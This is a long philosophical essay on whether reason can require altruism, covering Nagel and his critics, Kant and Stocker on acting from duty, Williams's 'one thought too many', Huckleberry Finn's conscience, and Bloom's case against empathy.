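Nagel first had to answer Hume's claim that reasoning moves people only if they already care about something. He thought that this claim relies on a loose use of the word "desire". If a desire is whatever moves a person to act, then every act comes from a desire, but only by definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Kraut gives the example of someone who comes across a stranger who looks off-putting and seems to be in pain. She judges that she ought to offer help, and does so. One can say that she wanted to help, but her judgment about the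 stranger's need already explains what she did. Reason may therefore be able to move people, though this argument doesn't prove that it does.

Nagel's main argument is easier to follow with an example. Suppose that Anna and Ben are in neighboring hospital beds with severe burns.

1. Anna knows that a nurse will change her dressings tomorrow and that it will hurt. She has a reason to arrange for a painkiller today, whether or not she feels any dread. Tomorrow is as real as today, and "now" only picks out the moment at which she is thinking.
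2. Similarly, Anna is one person among others who are equally real, and "I" only picks out the person who is thinking.
3. She can therefore describe everyone on the ward without saying which patient she is. The patient in bed 4 has burns, and so does the patient in bed 5. Nagel calls this view of things the impersonal standpoint.
4. Anna judges that she has a reason to want her pain relieved, and to accept this judgment fully is to be ready to want the relief. If she really regards herself as one person among others, she must be able to make the same judgment about the patient in bed 4, with the same readiness, while ignoring the fact that she is that patient.
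5. She could not do this if the reason held only for her. She could observe that the patient in bed 4 has a reason to want relief, but the observation would give her no reason to want it.
6. So her reason must be one that holds for everybody, namely that this patient's pain is something anyone has reason to want stopped.
7. The same is true of the patient in bed 5. Anna has a reason to want Ben's pain relieved, and to help if she can, whatever she feels about him.

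Nagel thought that anyone who rejects the conclusion is a kind of solipsist. They may say that other people are real, but they make decisions as if only they were fully real.

He also appealed to resentment. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, connects this part of the argument with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a stranger were tormenting Anna, she would resent it as well as dislike it. In resenting it, she would think that her dislike is itself a reason for him to stop. If she expects him to respond to her pain even though he doesn't know her, she should accept that the pain of people she doesn't know gives her reasons too.

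This should trouble most egoists, because few can honestly say they would feel no resentment. The amoralist has given up resentment, so it doesn't trouble him. He will try to make his tormentor stop, but he won't think the tormentor has any reason to care.

### Is another person like a later time?

Nagel relies on a comparison between caring about one's future and caring about other people. The two cases differ because Anna will eventually feel the pain she fails to prevent in her own future, but she will never feel Ben's. If she takes some trouble now to get a painkiller for tomorrow, she will benefit from it herself, whereas if she takes the same trouble for Ben, the benefit goes to him. An egoist can therefore accept that it is arbitrary to favor the present merely because it is present, and still deny that it is arbitrary to favor herself.

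However, egoists can't be entirely comfortable with this reply. Sidgwick noticed that someone could question prudence in much the same way, by asking why he should give up a pleasure now for the sake of feelings he will have later. Derek Parfit developed the point. A man of twenty who saves for his retirement is saving for someone with a very different mind. If he asks why a stranger's interests should concern him, he may also find it hard to say why he should care about the interests of his older self.

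But a person convinced by the comparison may either care more about strangers, as Nagel hoped, or care less about his own old age. Nagel needs prudence to be a firm requirement of reason, and it looks less firm the more a person's older self resembles a stranger.

### Reasons for everyone and reasons for one person

The more serious problem is in steps 4 and 5. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it can be stated in general terms without referring to the person who has it, for example that an act would reduce misery in the world. A reason is agent-relative if stating it requires such a reference, for example that an act would be in the agent's own interest. If something would benefit Jones at Smith's expense, Jones has an agent-relative reason to want it to happen, and Smith has one to want it not to happen. Both kinds of reason are general, because anyone can understand them and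 work out who has them.

Anna can therefore be a consistent egoist. She may hold that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain, and she makes no exception for herself. She agrees that Ben is real, that he is suffering, and that he has every reason to call the nurse, but she denies that his reason is also a reason for her.

Nagel originally replied that Anna could not fully accept such a reason from the impersonal standpoint, because from there it would not make her want anything. But his account of agent-relative reasons in his 1979 lectures, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, undermines this reply. He said that someone who judges that a thing has agent-relative value is committed to wanting it only when she applies the judgment to the person she happens to be. If so, Anna can rationally make the judgment impersonally and want relief only once she remembers that she is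 the patient in bed 4.

In *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, an essay in an undergraduate journal, William Thomas (2026) tries to revive Nagel's original argument, which he says Nagel gave up after Nicholas Sturgeon criticized it in 1974. He imagines an observer who knows every fact about everybody, including what it is like to be each of them, and who then becomes one of them, Anna. When the observer thinks, "I am Anna," the thought contains no new information, since the observer already knew that Anna feels like Anna. Thomas concludes that the thought cannot supply a new reason to put Anna's interests first.

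Thomas's argument is ingenious, but people need more than a list of facts to act. If a patient has a complete chart of the ward but doesn't know which bed is hers, she won't know which arm to hold out for the injection. When she finds out which bed is hers, she may learn nothing about the ward that wasn't on the chart, but she now knows what to do. If knowing who one is can affect action that much, it might also affect one's reasons, and Thomas would have to show that it doesn't.

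Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005), argues that Nagel's argument and any other of its kind must fail. A general reason for this pessimism is that an egoist can agree that other people are real without agreeing to anything about what she should do. To get from their reality to a requirement to help them, a rationalist has to add that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone, which the egoist denies. Rationalists can still defend this claim by arguing that the alternative is too hard to believe, as Nagel later did.

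### Pain that is simply bad

By 1979 Nagel no longer claimed to have a proof. He imagined a burn patient who understands why he and his groaning neighbor each have a reason to take a painkiller for their own pain, but asks why he should want his neighbor to have one. Nagel called this question "crazy." He answered that pain is awful, and the neighbor's pain is just as awful as the patient's own.

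Nagel gave two arguments for this. If pain is bad only for the person who feels it, then Anna has a reason to take a painkiller, but nobody else has a reason to give her one. Everybody would be pursuing relief that doesn't matter when viewed from outside, which Nagel found very peculiar. He also argued that the wish to be rid of pain is not a personal project. People don't choose to want their pain to stop, and wanting it to stop isn't what makes it bad. So there seems to be no reason to think that its badness depends on whose pain it is.

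George Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objected that the equal awfulness of everyone's pain doesn't establish this. Anna's pain may be as awful for her as Ben's is for him, but Nagel would still have to show that the awfulness itself gives everyone a reason. Carlson is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but Nagel had already conceded this. He thought the egoist's view was consistent but unreasonable, and admitted to being "somewhat handicapped" by finding his own view self-evident. Their main disagreement is about who has to produce an argument. Nagel's position is the more natural one, since people who see a stranger in agony don't usually wonder whether it matters. Still, he gives an amoralist who doesn't find his view self-evident no further reason to believe it.

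Christine Korsgaard offers a less ambitious account of what Nagel might have meant. She distinguishes the idea that suffering is bad in itself from the idea that it is bad for everyone *because* it is bad for the sufferer. On the second view, reasons arise from how people relate to one another, and someone's pain becomes a reason for others when they come to share that person's ends. This view does not depend on values existing independently of anyone who could respond to them. But it is even less likely to give the amoralist a reason to help, since the amoralist doesn't want to share anyone's ends.

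Reasons that hold for everyone may also fail to move some people. In *Nagel's Internalism*, Adrian Piper describes spotting a wasp on another person's hamburger and feeling an overwhelming need to stop them from biting into it. But she points out that vivid awareness of someone else's need can also make people feel assaulted or manipulated, so that they withdraw. If so, recognizing that others are equally real will not reliably lead people to help, which counts against Nagel's view that this recognition moves people by itself. People who withdraw may still have a reason to help.

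### How much would reason demand?

If every pain gives everyone a reason, people will have a great many reasons to help. Nagel acknowledged that from an objective standpoint the values of other lives threaten to drown out one's own. Kraut thinks this counts against the theory. A defender could reply that other people's interests provide only very weak reasons, but Kraut considers this ad hoc and thinks it would leave the view barely different from egoism. He finds it hard to believe that we have to choose between egoism, which demands no altruism, and Nagel's early view, which demands too much.

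Nagel's later view is more moderate, because he came to accept that some reasons are agent-relative. If someone badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a strong reason to practice, but other people have little reason to care whether she does. If she has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. Roughly, Nagel thought that aversions people can't help, such as the aversion to pain, give everyone reasons, while ambitions people have adopted give reasons mainly to the people who have them. He also recognized special reasons to look after one's own children and other people one is close to.

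Another group of agent-relative reasons concerns what people may do to one another. In one of Nagel's examples, a driver has crashed on a lonely road and his passengers are badly injured. At the only house nearby, a frightened woman has locked herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside the door. The driver could probably make her reveal where her car keys are by twisting the child's arm. Most people would see a serious dilemma. But if only agent-neutral reasons existed, the driver should obviously twist the arm, because that is a much smaller evil than failing to get his passengers to a hospital. Nagel took the dilemma to suggest that people have a special reason not to do such things themselves, though he wasn't certain that reasons of this kind exist.

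All this leaves people some room to live their own lives, but it only partly answers Kraut. Nagel still held that if you and a stranger are both injured and you have only one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger if their pain is much worse than yours. There are always strangers in great pain somewhere, so the pianist may have a reason to practice but a stronger reason to spend the afternoon helping them. Nagel did not say how to weigh the two. He suggested giving much of the responsibility to political institutions, so that individuals would not have to carry it alone.

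Kraut describes a more limited duty to help people in need when doing so is not too burdensome. It rests on a rule that applies equally to everyone and weighs each person's own interests against the claims of others. This is closer to what most people believe. But someone who accepts it must already think that the claims of others count, so it does nothing to persuade the amoralist. A demanding conclusion may also be true. If Nagel was right about pain, people may have more reason to help than they would like.

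### If no argument succeeds

None of these arguments shows that the amoralist contradicts himself. The best of them is Nagel's later claim that pain is bad whoever has it, which gives even an unfeeling person a reason to help. But the argument for it depends on what is reasonable to believe, and someone could reject the claim without making a logical error.

If it fails too, people who feel compassion still have a justification for helping. A visitor who pities Ben is responding fittingly to his pain, and she can reasonably call the nurse without first persuading the whole ward. But her compassion cannot oblige the patient across the room who feels nothing to help. If Ben's pain is a reason for her only because she cares about him, it is not a reason for someone who doesn't care.

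The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* discusses his theory that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to see it by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about. Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly and is unmoved by anything people tell him. They can call him selfish or brutal and say that things would be better if he were kinder. But if nothing he cares about could lead him to be kinder, Williams thought it was a mistake to insist that he has a reason to be.

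A rationalist can reply that Williams confused having a reason with being able to respond to one. Someone who stubbornly ignores the evidence still has a reason to believe what it supports. Perhaps a callous person similarly has a reason to help but cannot appreciate it. Philosophers still disagree about whether reasons for action resemble reasons for belief in this respect.

Williams's theory excuses fewer people than it may seem to, because deliberation includes imagination and most people care about somebody. If the man who looks after his sick mother pictured a stranger's illness clearly enough, he could come to see that it is much like hers. Mencius similarly told the king to extend to his subjects the compassion he had felt for the ox. If a person cares about nobody, or refuses to make the comparison, other people can still blame him, and the law can still make him pay taxes for the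 sick.

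## Is help better or worse when the helper has a justification in mind?

### Kant's friend of humanity

Most people who help someone already feel something for that person, so they don't need an argument to move them. Kant thought such help could still lack moral worth. In the *Groundwork*, he describes people so sympathetic that they delight in making others happy, with no thought of vanity or advantage. He considers what they do right and amiable, deserving of "praise and encouragement, but not esteem."

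Kant then supposes that one of these people suffers a grief that extinguishes all his sympathy. The man can still help others, but he is too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He overcomes this numbness and helps anyway, solely from duty. Kant holds that his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time. He says much the same of a man who has always been cold, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do likewise. If this man helps from duty, he has a higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

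Kant objects that the sympathetic man does right partly by luck. He compares sympathy to the love of honor, which deserves praise when it happens to serve the common good. Such motives make right conduct "contingent and precarious", because they can also lead to wrong conduct. *Kant on Rational Sympathy* (Vilhauer, 2024) mentions the Kant scholar Barbara Herman's example of an onlooker who is moved by sympathy to help a thief struggling to carry his loot. In an example from Kant's lectures, a judge feels so much sympathy that he fails to hand down a just sentence. A kind motive can fail even when nobody else suffers. Richard Kraut points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone may sincerely want to benefit another person but be wrong about what would do so.

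A person who acts from duty can also help a thief by mistake, if he doesn't know what is in the sack. But when he finds out, his concern to act rightly gives him a reason to put it down, whereas sympathy for the thief doesn't, since the thief is still struggling. Sympathy for the victim might, but only if he happens to feel it. This is a fair objection to relying on sympathy alone, though Kant overstates it when he says that motives other than duty lead to wrong acts more often than to right ones, since most people struggling with heavy loads are not thieves.

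Whether someone has any sympathy to act on is also a matter of luck. Nobody chooses to be born warm or cold, and grief can dull anyone's sympathy. If moral worth required warm feelings, Kant's cold man could never earn it, however hard he tried. According to Alan Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, Williams saw in this wish to keep luck out of morality "the ideal that human existence can ultimately be just." Williams did not share Kant's hope, which he thought belonged to a system of ideas that distorts ethical life.

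### What Kant did not say against sympathy

The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked Kant in a verse about a man who enjoys helping his friends and so doubts his own virtue. The man is told to try to despise them, so that he can do his duty with aversion. Vilhauer considers this unfair, because Kant never recommends avoiding sympathy or cultivating dislike. As long as Kant's friend of humanity enjoys helping, it is hard to tell whether he would help without the enjoyment, so Kant takes it away to show that duty can move a person by itself. The example doesn't show that an act from duty loses worth when the agent also feels sympathy, or that sympathetic people have no sense of duty.

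In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that people have a duty to take an active, sympathetic part in the fate of others. He even called compassion one of the impulses that nature gave us to do what the thought of duty alone would not accomplish. In a passage quoted in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, he described a conditional duty to use our natural feelings "as a means to promoting active and rational benevolence."

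Vilhauer reconciles the two books by distinguishing natural sympathy from rational sympathy. Natural sympathy spreads between people like warmth or an infection. In rational sympathy, a person chooses to imagine someone else's situation from the inside and controls the resulting feeling. Vilhauer argues that Kant's ethics requires this ability, because Kant wants people to adopt one another's goals and not merely promote them. If a friend wants to restore her grandfather's boat, a helper can hardly adopt that goal without imagining what the boat means to her. Vilhauer suggests that even the grieving man may be sympathizing in this controlled way. This reading seems to conflict with Kant's remark that the distress of others doesn't touch the man, but Kant clearly wanted more feeling in a helper than the *Groundwork* suggests.

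### The visitor who came out of duty

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, asks you to imagine that you are in the hospital, recovering from a long illness. You are bored and restless when Smith visits you again. He has come all the way across town to cheer you up, and you tell him what a good friend he is. Smith protests that he always tries to do his duty. You take this for modesty at first, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up, not because you are friends.

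Kant would find moral worth in a visit made from duty, but Stocker thinks Smith's visit lacks it because Smith's motive has too little to do with you. Like Schopenhauer's Caius, who spared his rival for the sake of a principle, Smith is thinking about the wrong thing. Whether he is following a rule or trying to do the most good, anyone with the same needs could have taken your place.

The example shows that a friend who acts only from duty leaves out part of friendship. Stocker argues that love and friendship partly consist in caring about a particular person for their own sake, so nobody can provide them out of duty or a wish to increase the general good. But he has not shown that duty is a poor motive for helping strangers. If Smith were a volunteer who visited patients he had never met, you could hardly complain that he hadn't come out of friendship. According to *Morality and Happiness*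 in The New York Review of Books, it makes no important difference whether people help a child because the child needs it or because it is their duty, and both motives may be at work. That is plausible if the child is a stranger, but less so if the child is their own.

Stocker is also closer to Kant than he sounds. He accepts that love sometimes weakens, and that duty can then secure a minimum of what love normally provides. Suppose that Smith had just lost his brother, felt nothing for anybody, and forced himself to cross town because he owed it to a friend. Most patients would be touched by this. In Stocker's version, Smith's visit disappoints because duty is his ordinary reason for seeing his friends. Stocker suggests that how often people act toward their family from duty instead of love is a rough measure of how much love is missing.

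Help given with a justification in mind can disappoint even when the helper is also affectionate. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a husband, John, who is plainly fond of his wife, Anne, and goes out of his way for her. When a friend remarks on this, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He adds that he enjoys it, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. None of this is false or selfish, but Anne might have hoped that "It's Anne" would be part of the answer. John treats his affection as one more fact that makes him a suitable person to look after her.

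### One thought too many

The legal philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning, both in equal danger, and can save only one. As Daniel Callcut explains, Fried defended saving the wife. He argued that no impartial reason favors either person, and that the stranger's husband could just as easily have been the one in a position to help, so letting the marriage decide is no more unfair than drawing lots.

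Williams objected to bringing in this defense at all. The wife might hope that her husband would be moved simply by the thought that she was his wife. If he also thinks that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many."

Unlike Smith, the man loves the person he helps. His love is enough to move him, and the only thing wrong is his further thought that morality allows the rescue. So if Williams is right, a justification can spoil an act of love even when it doesn't replace the loving motive. The rescue may still be justified, and the stranger may still matter. Callcut adds that Williams was only partly concerned with whether a loving husband could stop to consider what morality permits in an emergency. He was more concerned that an ideal husband wouldn't think in such a detached way even if he could.

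Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes the philosopher Troy Jollimore, who thinks the husband must see his wife's danger as so important that it "simply drives everything else from his mind." Another philosopher, Raja Halwani, replied that this "sounds terrible." Halwani's view is more convincing, because the husband should be able to notice a life belt within reach that he could throw to the stranger as he enters the water.

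### Duty in the background

Barbara Herman answered Williams in *Integrity and Impartiality* (1983), using an account of duty she had set out in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). She argued that a sense of duty can work in two ways. It can move someone to act, as it moves Smith. It can also serve as a limiting condition, a standing commitment not to do anything wrong, whatever one's other motives. For example, a customer who buys milk because the children want breakfast isn't thinking about theft, but she wouldn't leave without paying.

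On this view, the man can dive in out of love alone. Morality requires only that he would not do it if it were wrong. Philosophers call this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what he would do in circumstances that may never arise. Marcia Baron, who defends a similar view, says that a person who acts from duty always has this condition available but isn't always thinking about it.

Herman's distinction also helps with the earlier examples. Smith could visit you because he likes you, and still be ready to leave if his daughter had an accident. A sympathetic onlooker with the same commitment would help people with heavy loads but not someone robbing a museum, so his help would depend much less on luck. Herman still agreed with Kant that an act has moral worth only if duty motivates it. But she did not think that people should always aim for moral worth, or that an act without it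 is defective. If she is right, Kant can deny that the sympathetic man's act has moral worth without criticizing him.

### Loving someone for the greater good

Utilitarians can similarly separate their standard of right action from their decision procedure. R. M. Hare worked out this distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature, such as keeping promises, and they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians about which principles to have and what to do when principles conflict. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do all its thinking at the critical level. Human beings lack time and information, and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best, so they usually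 do better to trust good intuitive principles. Hare thought that parents' special concern for their own children is one of these good principles, because concern spread evenly over all the world's children would be too thin to protect any of them.

Railton puts more weight on what people care about than on which rules they follow. He describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to devote himself to the game for its own sake. The player does so, enjoys it more, and wins more often. He still wants to win, and he would have given up the new approach if his play had got worse. But on the court he no longer thinks about the score, and his love of the game is real.

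Railton thinks people can care about morality in a similar way. *The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes his "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone who is committed to living as consequentialism requires but isn't especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, who says he looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan gives a broader justification only when a friend asks about needier people. He then explains that the world is better for having marriages like theirs, although family can't always come first.

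Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities. One week she sounds so low that he buys an extra plane ticket to see her. The fare could have paid for a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton allows that the well might have done more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and any harm to the marriage. If so, the trip was wrong by the consequentialist standard. But a man whose character ruled out such trips might do less good over his lifetime, so Juan may be right to be the kind of husband who sometimes makes them.

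*The Alienation Objection* also describes a reply that doesn't separate motives from standards, which is that a utilitarian's motives can include direct concern for particular people. Smith might then care about you for your own sake, and about every other patient in the same way. This answers the charge that utilitarians care only about a total, but it doesn't fully answer Stocker, since people want their friends to care about them more than about everyone else in the ward.

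### Is a readiness to check already too much?

In *"One Thought Too Many"* (2012), Susan Wolf argued that these replies treat Williams's objection as a complaint about timing. They imply that the husband shouldn't consult morality while his wife is drowning, but that he should still be someone who would leave her in the water if saving her were morally wrong, and that he may work this out in a quiet moment. Wolf thought that this could be one thought too many even then. She doubted that a person's deepest love has to be conditional on moral permission, though she was not recommending indifference to morality. A review of *The Variety of Values* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews connects her work with the more general claim that people need "the freedom to live lives that they can find to be good and rewarding" and won't have it if morality overrides everything else.

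Cocking and Oakley (1995) had raised a related objection to Railton. They argued that a consequentialist friend's dispositions are a problem, not only his motives, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. A manager may be very fond of an employee and never think about profits when they have lunch, but if he would drop her as soon as she stopped being useful to the firm, they are not quite friends. Likewise, Juan may never think about the general good when he is with Linda, but he is prepared to leave her for its sake.

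Railton had already considered part of this objection. He pointed out that nearly every commitment has conditions. A woman can be devoted to both her husband and her child for their own sakes, even though she can't put both first if she has to choose. Friendships also change when people move away or grow apart, but this doesn't prove that the friends never cared. Still, it matters what the conditions are. Linda could accept that Juan might leave if they made each other miserable, but she might find it harder to accept that he would leave a happy marriage because he could do more good elsewhere.

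Callcut sharpens the conflict by changing Fried's example. The husband is now the ship's captain, and he must choose between his wife and a group of passengers he could easily rescue. Callcut assumes it would be wrong for the captain to save his wife. If the captain meets the counterfactual condition, he will therefore let her drown. Callcut finds it neither realistic nor attractive to suppose that love extends only as far as morality permits.

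J. David Velleman tried to remove the conflict by arguing that love is a moral emotion. In his view, to love someone is to be fully open to the value that every person has as a rational being. The husband should still save his wife before a stranger, but his reasons come from the commitments of their marriage, not essentially from love. Callcut thinks this gets love wrong, because the obvious reason for the man to save her is that he loves her, and he loves her partly for qualities that strangers don't share.

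Callcut is right that love and impartial duty can conflict, but this doesn't show which the captain should follow. His wife might long for him to come to her and still believe he ought to go to the others. Callcut also concedes that love doesn't include a promise to do absolutely anything for the other person. A husband who would throw strangers out of a lifeboat to make room for his wife is frightening, and he might well frighten her too.

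People benefit when those who love them are willing to check sometimes whether their help is right. Railton mentions overprotective spouses, friends who indulge each other's destructive habits, and parents who favor one child. Affection can blind these people to what others need or deserve, and he calls it romanticism to think that they should never step back from it. Strangers have even less reason to object to a helper who checks. A donor who asks whether a charity's wells still work a year later isn't betraying anybody, although some people may distrust him for calculating.

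### Government House

Williams had a different objection to theories whose own principles imply that people should keep them out of mind. Sidgwick accepted that, on utilitarian principles, it may sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Williams called such views "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors, because in this arrangement a small group knows what makes acts right and encourages everyone else to live by simpler rules.

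Another of Stocker's examples, which he used to make a point about inquiry, shows what is wrong with this. A patient confined to a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist answers, "Very soon." The patient then learns that this psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks is good for them to hear. Even if the answer is true and kindly meant, the two can no longer have an ordinary conversation. The subjects of a utilitarian Government House would be in the same position if they found out why their rulers praised honesty.

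In Hare's theory the same person can think at both levels, so he didn't need a ruling class. Williams thought this only moved the division inside the person. Within a friendship, a loyal woman sees her friend's trouble as a reason to help, but when she thinks critically, she has to regard her loyalty as a device that produces good results. Williams doubted that anyone could hold these two views together for long. Stocker agreed. He thought that once people believe something beyond love has to justify what they do for those they love, they can carry on only through something like self-deception.

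Railton's tennis player is a good answer to the charge of self-deception, because he knows why he took up his new attitude to the game. Similarly, many people know that their friendships make them happier and still care about their friends.

Williams's objection is stronger when the two levels disagree about a single act. If Juan calculates before boarding that the well would do more good, he has to believe the trip is wrong and take it anyway. He can do this without contradicting himself, because judging an act is different from judging the character behind it, but his theory won't help him much in deciding whether to board. He could avoid the difficulty by not calculating, but then he would be avoiding the standard because he suspects it would count against the trip.

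### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Unlike the helpers discussed so far, Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has principles that aren't good enough to serve as a check on his feelings. Huck, a white boy from a slaveholding town, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near what they hope is free territory, Jim talks about buying his wife and children out of slavery, or having someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is shocked. He believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't give Jim up, so he says the man is white and lets them believe there is smallpox on board.

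Huck thinks he has been weak, not that he was right. Since he would have felt just as bad if he had betrayed Jim, he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest.

Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has several arguments for turning Jim in and only a feeling against it, but fortunately he acts on the feeling. Bennett contrasted him with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS generals that the mass murder of Jews was a hard task and praised them for remaining decent while carrying it out. On Bennett's reading, Himmler had some human sympathies but let his principles overcome them. Stocker remarks that Adolf Eichmann's victims would have been much better off if Eichmann had not been motivated to do what he thought he ought to do.

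In these cases, Kant's argument about luck also counts against the sense of duty. A conscientious person does right only if his beliefs about duty are sound, and Huck got his from a society that bought and sold people. Kant could reply that Huck's supposed duty is not a duty, because slavery fails any proper test of what everyone could will. This is a good defense of Kant's principle, but it doesn't help the many people who sincerely try to do their duty and are mistaken about what it is. Bennett thought people should keep their principles but sometimes test them against their sympathies.

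Nomy Arpaly disagreed with Bennett about what Huck was responding to. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argued that Huck has spent enough time with Jim to see him as a person, with hopes and fears much like his own. Huck can't betray Jim because he sees that Jim is a person, which is also what makes helping him right, even though Huck never puts this to himself as a reason. She concluded that Huck deserves moral credit, because moral worth depends on responding to the right reasons, not on believing that one has them. Julia Markovits (2010) similarly argued that an act has moral worth if the agent's motivating reasons match the reasons that justify it.

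If Arpaly has described Huck correctly, he differs from the onlooker who helped the thief. The onlooker helped because a man was struggling with a load, which doesn't justify helping with a burglary. Huck's motive matches the justification for his act, but he doesn't recognize the match, and other philosophers think this matters. Paulina Sliwa (2016) argued that moral worth requires knowing that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King (2020) argued that people who respond to the right reasons without trying to act rightly do the right thing only by accident. Huck was trying to do the right thing when he got into the canoe, and he thinks he failed.

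Both sides have a point, because Huck could get credit for two things. He deserves a good deal for caring about Jim at some risk to himself, but none for sticking to his moral convictions, because he acted against them. If only the second kind of credit is moral, Huck ranks below a boy who protects Jim coldly because he has read that slavery is wrong. That seems too hard on Huck.

Still, Huck never decides that slavery is wrong, and his concern for Jim does not become a view about anyone else. Later in the novel he invents a steamboat accident, and when a woman asks whether anybody was hurt, he says no, then adds that it killed a Black man. He is playing a part, so the answer may not show what he thinks. If he had decided that slavery was wrong, he would have had a reason to protect a runaway he had never met, and he could still have cared as much about Jim.

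## Does compassion send help where it is most needed?

Huck's concern for Jim led him to do the right thing, but it extended only to one man he knew well. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think emotional empathy is generally selective in this way. People who feel someone's pain are more likely to help that person, even if somebody else needs help more. Bloom would rather people relied on compassion guided by reasoning. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on whether compassion is less selective than empathy.

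### Bloom's spotlight

In the 2016 Carnegie Council lecture *Against Empathy*, Bloom summarized his book of the same name. He objects to emotional empathy as a moral guide, but not to kindness or to understanding what other people think and feel, which he regards as a form of intelligence that successful con men and torturers also have. He compares emotional empathy to a spotlight, because people care more about whoever they point it at, but tend to point it at those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves. In his view, nobody can empathize with more than one or two people at a time.

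One of Bloom's examples is Natalee Holloway, an American who disappeared on vacation in Aruba in 2005. According to the psychologist Paul Slovic, the television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people. This is weak evidence about empathy, since editors also favor mysteries. He has better evidence from a European experiment in which male soccer fans lay in a brain scanner and watched another man receive shocks. Brain regions that respond to one's own pain became active when the fans believed he supported their team. If they believed he supported a rival team, this response dropped and regions associated with pleasure became active.

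Bloom also argues that empathy can do harm, because nobody can feel the pain of people who would have suffered but didn't. Suppose a vaccine program saves many children, but one little girl falls ill from the vaccine and dies. People would feel for her and her family, and the program would probably close. Nobody would grieve for the children it would have saved, because nobody could identify them. Bloom thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts in the 1980s, when a prisoner named Willie Horton committed a rape and an assault while on furlough. The state ended the furlough program, although Bloom says analyses at the time suggested it was reducing such crimes.

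Bloom also says that giving money to child beggars in some countries supports criminal organizations that enslave and often maim children. When he mentioned this on the radio, a pastor on the same show was shocked. She said that she loved giving to beggars and found it far more intimate than donating on a charity's website. Years later, Bloom thought of an answer, that the choice depends on whether you want a warm feeling or a better world.

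### Can empathy make people cruel?

Bloom argues that empathy can lead to violence. Politicians who want a war often tell stories about the enemy's victims, and lynch mobs in the American South often acted on stories about white women being raped. In one of Bloom's experiments, participants read a fictional story about captors torturing and killing a group of journalists in Egypt or Kenya. The participants then said how the American government should respond, from doing nothing to launching a ground invasion. More empathic participants favored harsher responses.

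Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply that empathy amplifies this aggression but doesn't cause it. People are disposed to strike back at anyone who harms those they care about, and they would be angry at the torturers even without imagining the torture very vividly. Empathy can also restrain anger if people extend it to the offender. This account of how empathy and aggression are connected is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Bloom's point that in practice people hear mainly about the victims on their own side, and few politicians who want a war will ask voters to imagine the enemy's fear.

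Bloom says that low empathy doesn't predict which psychopaths will offend again, whereas aggression and poor self-control do. He adds that researchers have found no connection between low empathy and aggression among people in general. This is his answer to the worry that a lack of empathy is more dangerous than an excess, since psychopaths have little of it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that psychopaths control themselves poorly partly because they don't imagine their own future suffering, such as a prison sentence. If so, their impulsiveness and their coldness toward others may have a common source. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why psychopaths are also reckless with their own lives.

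### What should replace empathy?

Prinz agrees with most of Bloom's charges against empathy and adds that it is not very motivating. Persson and Savulescu point out that this is hard to reconcile with those charges, since a feeling that barely moves people could not mislead them much. Prinz would prefer people to rely on anger and guilt. He suggests that they judge types of action, such as stealing or torture, and try not to think about particular victims, so that their sympathies don't bias them.

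This might work for a juror, but it is a poor guide to helping, because much suffering comes from disease or natural disasters, where there is nobody to be angry with. Persson and Savulescu add that parents can teach their children to be outraged by things that harm nobody, such as working on Sundays. To explain why torture is worse than working on Sundays, people have to think about what torture does to someone.

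Bloom proposes "rational compassion," in which compassion supplies the motive and reasoning decides where the help goes. He agrees with Hume that reasoning alone doesn't move people, but denies that the motive has to come from sharing other people's pain. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes his description of compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others." He thinks people can have compassion for those not yet born, or for everyone caught in a disaster, without picturing any one of them. It would be odd to talk of having empathy for millions of malaria victims, but normal to be concerned about them.

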